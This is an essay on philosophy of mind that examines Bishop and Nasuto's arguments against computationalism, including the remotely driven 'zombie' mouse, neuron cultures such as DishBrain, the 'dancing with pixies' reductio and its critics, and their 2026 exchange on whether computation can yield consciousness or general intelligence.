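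The word "zombie" is misleading too. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically and behaviourally identical to a conscious one but has no experience. Gradinaru's mouse behaves very oddly, and there is no reason to think it stops being conscious when the light comes on. In the 2013 chapter, Nasuto and Bishop allow that such a mouse would experience the world in a way that fits its imposed movements, but they argue that it lacks understanding or "ownership" of those movements.

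Nasuto and colleagues later compare the remotely driven mouse to a patient with alien hand syndrome, whose hand acts without, and often against, the patient's will. The patient doesn't know why the hand acts as it does, but can see what it is doing as well as anyone else can. Owning an action is therefore different from understanding it. If the hand of a Chinese speaker with this condition wrote a sentence in Chinese, the speaker would disown the sentence but could still read it.

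The step from the mouse to the animat has a more serious problem, because light could produce the lever presses in two different ways. A computer might work out the replies and use the light only to move the paws. The mouse would then be something like a printer, and we could infer no more about the whole system from its ignorance than we could about Hao from Searle's. Alternatively, the light might train the brain until the mouse could respond to the characters by pressing the levers without help. Nasuto and Bishop seem to intend this, since they write of conditioning the brain in the way Bakkum and colleagues conditioned their culture. But their evidence that the behaviour would stay alien to the animal is Gradinaru's mouse, which learned nothing and stopped turning when the light went off.

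The mouse also has its own mind, which the light overrides. If someone seizes your hand and makes it write Chinese, you won't learn what the characters mean, but that doesn't show that your neurons couldn't support an understanding of Chinese under better conditions. A culture has no prior wishes to override, and training changes its own connections. If outside control is what prevents the mouse from understanding, the mouse may be a less favourable case than the culture, though Nasuto and Bishop treat it as more favourable because it has a better body.

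### The 2015 reply and its exception

By 2015 Nasuto and colleagues had an answer that also covers trained cultures. It extends their point that programmers impose the constraints on a computation from outside. Stimulating a culture or a rat's brain, they say, imposes constraints on living tissue in the same way, so both are "formal computational systems" that happen to be made partly or wholly of biological material. On this view it makes no difference whether the experimenter drives the neurons or trains them, since the goal is the experimenter's either way.

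This answers part of the objection, but it may also rule out ordinary teaching. A child learning Chinese does not choose what the words mean and must accept other people's corrections. Nasuto and colleagues can reply that constraints acquire meaning when a selection process gives them a function for the system itself. The child has uses for Chinese, whereas Bakkum's culture gained nothing by making the animat move in the right direction. That distinction is fair, but it depends on the learner's needs, so the source of the constraints matters much less than the reply suggests.

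A footnote in the 2015 article supports the same conclusion. Nasuto and colleagues say the rodent is very unlikely ever to understand what the experimenter makes it do, unless the imposed behaviour exactly matches what would be natural for it, given all its needs and desires at that moment. For example, the light might steer a hungry mouse to food just when it would have gone there anyway. The light would still cause the movement, so if the mouse can understand what it is doing, outside causation is not enough to prevent understanding. The second premise, about the direction of causation, would then have to be replaced by a claim about whether the behaviour suits the animal.

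Recent experiments have also made "outside" harder to define. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) describes a mouse solving a problem by touch while light stimulated selected neurons in its cortex. The mouse's own brain activity guided, in real time, which groups of neurons the light activated. The 2013 chapter imagined such a loop as a way of imposing behaviour, but here the equipment was responding to the mouse as it performed a task.

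### A different mouse in 2026

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) changed the zombie mouse in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They now ask what it would be for a mouse to behave exactly as a real mouse does, avoiding predators and looking for food, yet have no inner life. They say they introduced the thought experiment to make this point vivid, but the 2013 mouse behaved abnormally and stayed conscious. The new version is much closer to the philosophers' zombie, and its subject is consciousness.

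The new version of the mouse also lacks whatever experimental support the old one had, since no experiment has produced a normally behaving mouse without experience. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 footnote, because a mouse that always behaved as its needs required would meet the condition under which Nasuto and colleagues allowed that imposed behaviour might come to be understood. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that the new mouse has no needs, because nothing is at stake for it. But a mouse with a living body does have needs, so they would no longer be describing the 2013 animal.

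The same paper calls the Reading robot a "reductio" of the idea that adding living tissue to a computational system is enough to produce a mind, because the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. The robot does count against the view that any living neurons would be enough. But its only task was to avoid walls, which gave it hardly any opportunity to show understanding, so we can infer little from it about what a better-trained culture might achieve.

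### Neuron cultures since the chapter

The best-known later culture is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022. They connected human or mouse neurons to a version of the video game Pong, in which the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and rallies became longer with practice. Kagan and colleagues wrote in their article's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which they meant that the neurons responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Other neuroscientists objected in 2023 that the results did not justify such language. The dispute was partly about the word, since most people take sentience to involve feeling. In Kagan's sense, a culture could be sentient without feeling or understanding anything.

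Schottlender and colleagues use the more modest phrase "learning-like adaptation", and call DishBrain the first clear example of it in a closed loop. Such research has since become much easier to do. Cortical Labs sells a ready-made system, the CL-1, and, like the company FinalSpark, lets researchers experiment on living neurons over the internet. But researchers still lack agreed ways to encode signals for the neurons, interpret their responses and compare results.

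Schottlender and colleagues also place these systems outside the traditional theory of computation, because their abilities come from physical adaptation and interaction rather than from a formal procedure. This conflicts with the 2015 claim that animats are formal computational systems. If the survey is right, Searle's argument applies to the software that connects the neurons to their task but not to the neurons themselves, so the case against the animat has to rest on the limits of its body.

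## How does the chapter relate to "dancing with pixies"?

Bishop's second argument against computationalism, which he calls "dancing with pixies", concerns phenomenal experience. It appeared in 2002 in the collection on the Chinese Room that he edited with Preston. The 2013 chapter does not use it.

The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, in which Bishop assumes a claim to show that it leads to something unbelievable. He assumes that running the right program is enough to produce experience. If so, he argues, every open physical system (one exposed to outside influences) has experience too, even a cup of tea, and "little pixies are dancing everywhere". This is a kind of panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious. Bishop thinks modern science makes panpsychism implausible, so he rejects the assumption.

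Some philosophers accept panpsychism, but this version is stranger. By the same reasoning, the cup of tea would go through the states of every program that could run in the time available, so it would have all of those programs' experiences at once.

### How a cup of tea could run a program

The idea comes from Putnam, who proposed computationalism in the 1960s and later turned against it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, Bishop (2004) defends the weaker claim that any open system can match one run of such a machine.

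We can imagine a machine that cycles through three states, running for six ticks of a clock while a cup of tea cools beside it. Gravity, radiation and other influences keep disturbing the tea, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
| Tea | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |

Now let Q1 mean "S1 or S4", Q2 mean "S2 or S5", and Q3 mean "S3 or S6". With these labels, the tea goes through Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2, Q3, just as the machine does. The labels work only because the tea never repeats a state. If it were in S1 at both the first and second ticks, S1 would have to count as both Q1 and Q2.

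Somebody chose the labels to fit, which looks like cheating, but Bishop replies that every computer needs labels. Engineers treat 5 volts as "true" and 0 volts as "false" in one common type of circuit, but they treat a negative voltage as "true" in the RS-232 standard. He concludes that a physical system has computational states only relative to a mapping, whereas it has a mass regardless of how anyone describes it.

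Most programs also respond to inputs, so their next state isn't settled in advance. Bishop illustrates this with a wheel that Alan Turing described in 1950. It has three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3, and moves to the next one at each tick unless a brake holds it still. If nobody knows when the brake will be on, the possible futures branch at every tick. But if the brake is on for two ticks and then off for three, a wheel starting at Q1 must go through Q1, Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1. The tea can match this if Q1 means "S1, S2, S3 or S6", Q2 means S4 and Q3 means S5.

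A robot's control program is far larger, but with all its inputs fixed it also follows a single sequence of states. So if a robot feels happy solely because its program goes through certain states, the tea must feel happy too.

### Chalmers's objections

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) was a reply to Putnam, but its main objection also applies to Bishop. Chalmers argues that running a program takes more than going through the right states, because a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. If the brake had stayed on for one more tick, the wheel would have remained in Q1, but the tea would still have cooled to S4, which counts as Q2. He compares a system with only one possible sequence to a wind-up toy, or to a videotape of his life.

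Chalmers concedes a good deal to Putnam. Any system that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and even a mark on a rock could serve as the dial. If the system also records all its inputs and gives the right outputs, it implements any automaton with that behaviour. So a machine that always outputs zero could count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the result. He finds this counterintuitive and concludes that automata whose states have no parts are a poor model of the mind.

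Chalmers proposes automata whose states have many parts, as the state of a brain includes the states of its neurons. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and must change in the right way given the states of the others. To imitate this by Putnam's method, every part would have to contain a record of all the parts at the previous step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, times as long. The system would soon outgrow the known universe. Bishop describes this growth as a problem for any automaton with inputs, but Chalmers derives it only for automata with many parts.

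### Do the unused branches matter?

Bishop accepts that the tea does not implement the whole program. He says he needs only one run, for which the tea needs no more states than there are ticks. Douglas Hofstadter had objected to a similar argument by Searle on the grounds that such a mapping is available only after the run, once the inputs are known. Bishop answers that the experimenters could run the robot again from the same starting point with the same inputs. It would go through the same states and so have the same experience, and this time they would have the mapping in advance.

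He also needs to show that what the robot would have done with other inputs makes no difference to its experience. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), on which Nasuto commented in draft, adapts Chalmers's own argument about fading experience. A robot looks at a red square throughout and supposedly sees bright red. At each branch in its program, engineers delete a path that it will not take, until only one path remains. If the final robot sees nothing, its experience must have faded or vanished along the way, which Bishop finds absurd because each deletion removed only something that was never going to happen.

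He adds the case of a robot whose image memory is stuck on a picture of a red square. It can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program and data are unchanged, so its experience should also be unchanged. This case is less helpful, because the robot would still respond differently if something changed the contents of its memory. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who have lost all their senses. Their brains would still react if something stimulated the visual cortex, so they can still count as systems with inputs.

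Ron Chrisley, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that the unused branches are part of the machine's actual causal structure. According to Bishop, Chrisley argued that a robot that would have reacted differently to a blue square must differ physically from one that would not. Deleting a branch can also delete the instruction that checks the input, and that instruction runs while the robot is looking at red.

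Bishop responds with a program that keeps every check and removes only the code that would have run if a check had come out differently. The altered robot carries out the same instructions as the original. If experience depends only on the physical activity at the time, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin had argued, the two robots must have the same experience. This answers the objection about missing checks, but Chalmers can still say that experience depends on how a system is organised, including what it would do in other circumstances. Bishop also admits that his method works only for a simulated robot in a simulated world, where all the inputs can be known beforehand.

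Even if Bishop is right about unused branches, his argument does not yet extend to the cup of tea. The altered robot still has a processor and a memory whose parts affect one another, while the tea has only a succession of overall states that somebody has labelled. A computationalist could therefore agree that other possible inputs are irrelevant, but insist that the events in the actual run must cause one another in the way the program specifies. Deleting branches does not show that the tea meets this condition. To include the tea, Bishop still has to rely on Putnam's mapping, which ignores how the parts of the system interact.

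### Would the argument apply to the animat or the mouse?

If the reductio works, it shows that nothing has experience purely because it runs a program. It leaves open whether something that runs a program, or could be described as running one, has experience for some other reason. Bishop answers the worry that his argument would also rule out conscious brains by saying that it doesn't apply to theories that tie consciousness to the brain's continuous physical activity. Someone who thinks an animat is conscious because of its living neurons can give the same answer.

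The reductio also does not directly concern understanding. Bishop had already linked consciousness to understanding in 2004, before the chapter appeared, using Searle's "connection principle", which holds that any mental state must be capable, at least in principle, of becoming conscious. On this principle, if a program cannot produce consciousness, it cannot produce understanding either. In *Consciousness and Creativity*, an essay from about 2014, Bishop combines the pixies argument with the Chinese Room to argue that no purely computational system can feel or understand anything about its own creative work.

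The 2015 article by Nasuto and colleagues makes two claims that might connect the pixies argument with the chapter, though it does not set out the argument itself. One is that understanding includes felt experience, which they illustrate with Searle's failure to be amused by a joke in Chinese. If this is right, the pixies argument could supply what their reply to Haugeland lacked, a reason to think that Hao feels no amusement. But amusement is different from comprehension, since you can see why a joke is meant to be funny, and explain it to a friend, without finding it funny.

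The other claim is that a trained culture or a remotely driven rodent is a "formal computational system" because the experimenter imposes constraints on it from outside. This fits badly with Bishop's view that computation depends on an observer's description. If he is right, being computational isn't a fact about the mouse itself. Somebody could also describe an undisturbed mouse as a computer, and Putnam's mapping would let them describe it as running any program they liked. Neither description would take away anything the mouse feels or understands. Nasuto and colleagues grant that the driven rodent has experiences, so they cannot be using "computational" to deny it experience.

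They could drop the word and say only that the experimenter, rather than the mouse's own needs, determines what it does. That would be true of the mouse however anyone described it. But they would then be relying on the enactivist argument about needs, to which the pixies argument adds nothing.

### The two arguments together in 2026

Bishop and Nasuto brought their arguments together in *From Maps to Metabolism*, a response to Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he says his findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). The fallacy in his title is mistaking a computational description for a physical process. Physical quantities vary continuously, so somebody has to divide them into a limited set of meaningful states before there is anything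 to compute with. Lerchner says that this "mapmaker" must already have experience, and concludes that manipulating symbols cannot produce it.

Bishop and Nasuto agree with him, but point out that they, Searle and several others had made similar arguments earlier. They illustrate the role of the observer with an electronic gate that Bishop had also used in 2009. It outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because the output is true whenever at least one input is.

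The gate shows that one device can have two computational descriptions, but not that it can have any description. No way of labelling the voltages makes it compute whether its two inputs differ. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a footnote that the number of consistent descriptions falls as a system becomes more complex. Chalmers had already accepted that a single system can implement several computations, but maintained that whether it implements a particular one is an objective matter. The pixies argument depends on the much stronger claim that a cup of tea can match a run of any program.

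Bishop and Nasuto propose that consciousness depends on a metabolism through which a system maintains itself. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that the activity of a whole organism produces each of its parts, an idea close to autopoiesis. They also cite a proof by his student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this property completely or lacks it, so adding parts to a machine would never gradually bring it to life. But it doesn't follow from this proof that only systems with this property are conscious.

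The same gap affects their biological example, *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that learns to stop contracting when something disturbs it repeatedly. It learns this through calcium signalling and chemical changes to its receptors. This is good evidence that learning doesn't require neurons, but it doesn't show whether the cell feels anything.

Bishop and Nasuto do not rule out artificial consciousness. Lerchner likewise says in the abstract of *The Abstraction Fallacy* that his argument "does not rely on biological exclusivity". On both views, an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical makeup, but never because of its program alone. For Bishop and Nasuto, such a system would have to maintain itself and have a stake in its own survival.

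Bishop and Nasuto report a more recent objection from Chrisley, that computation might still be an essential part of what makes such a system conscious. By analogy, driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill, a strategy and a good pit crew, but that doesn't make the car irrelevant to a McLaren driver's victory. Bishop and Nasuto accept the logic, but reply that the physical car helps to win the race, not the description "McLaren", and that in the same way only physical processes make a system conscious. This overlooks the possibility that a computational description identifies which features of those processes matter, just as an engineer's description of the car may explain why it is fast.

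The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai challenges the appeal to observers more directly: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." People decide whether a voltage counts as 1 or 0, but their decision doesn't change how one voltage affects another. Kanai proposes that consciousness depends on this intrinsic causal organisation. His proposal would also block the pixies argument, because a cup of tea does not have the causal organisation of a robot's computer.

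Bishop and Nasuto grant that causal organisation exists independently of observers, but they object that "the right organisation" is an abstract type, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. The same is true of "self-maintaining metabolism", which many chemically different organisms share. Bishop and Nasuto try to avoid the problem by identifying each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, rather than consciousness in general with one type of process. But they still need to say what makes a process the relevant kind, and their answer is again a general description.

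Their other, more substantial reply is that two systems could have the same causal organisation even if only one of them had anything at stake, and Kanai's theory would treat them alike. That is a fault only if consciousness requires something to be at stake, and neither the pixies argument nor the logic gate example can settle that question.

### Could computation match every human ability?

Bishop and Nasuto end by claiming that computation alone cannot achieve artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a full replication of human intelligence in every area of life. This claim about ability does not follow from the pixies argument, since a system without experience might still do everything that a conscious person does.

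So they add the premise that consciousness has causal power, and mention several theories of how it might. The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested that the mind selects among chance events when neurons release chemical signals. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff appeal to quantum processes inside neurons, and Tom Froese to situations in which physics leaves more than one outcome open. Bishop and Nasuto claim only that these theories together make it possible that consciousness affects behaviour, not that any of them is correct.

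Even that premise would not be enough. Consciousness might help people do things that a computer can do in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Bishop and Nasuto accept that language models can reason, translate and write, often as well as competent people. By late 2026 AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, the subject from which Penrose drew his main example of thinking that no algorithm could reproduce. Bishop and Nasuto say that some abilities rooted in bodily life will always be out of reach, but they do not name a task that would test this.
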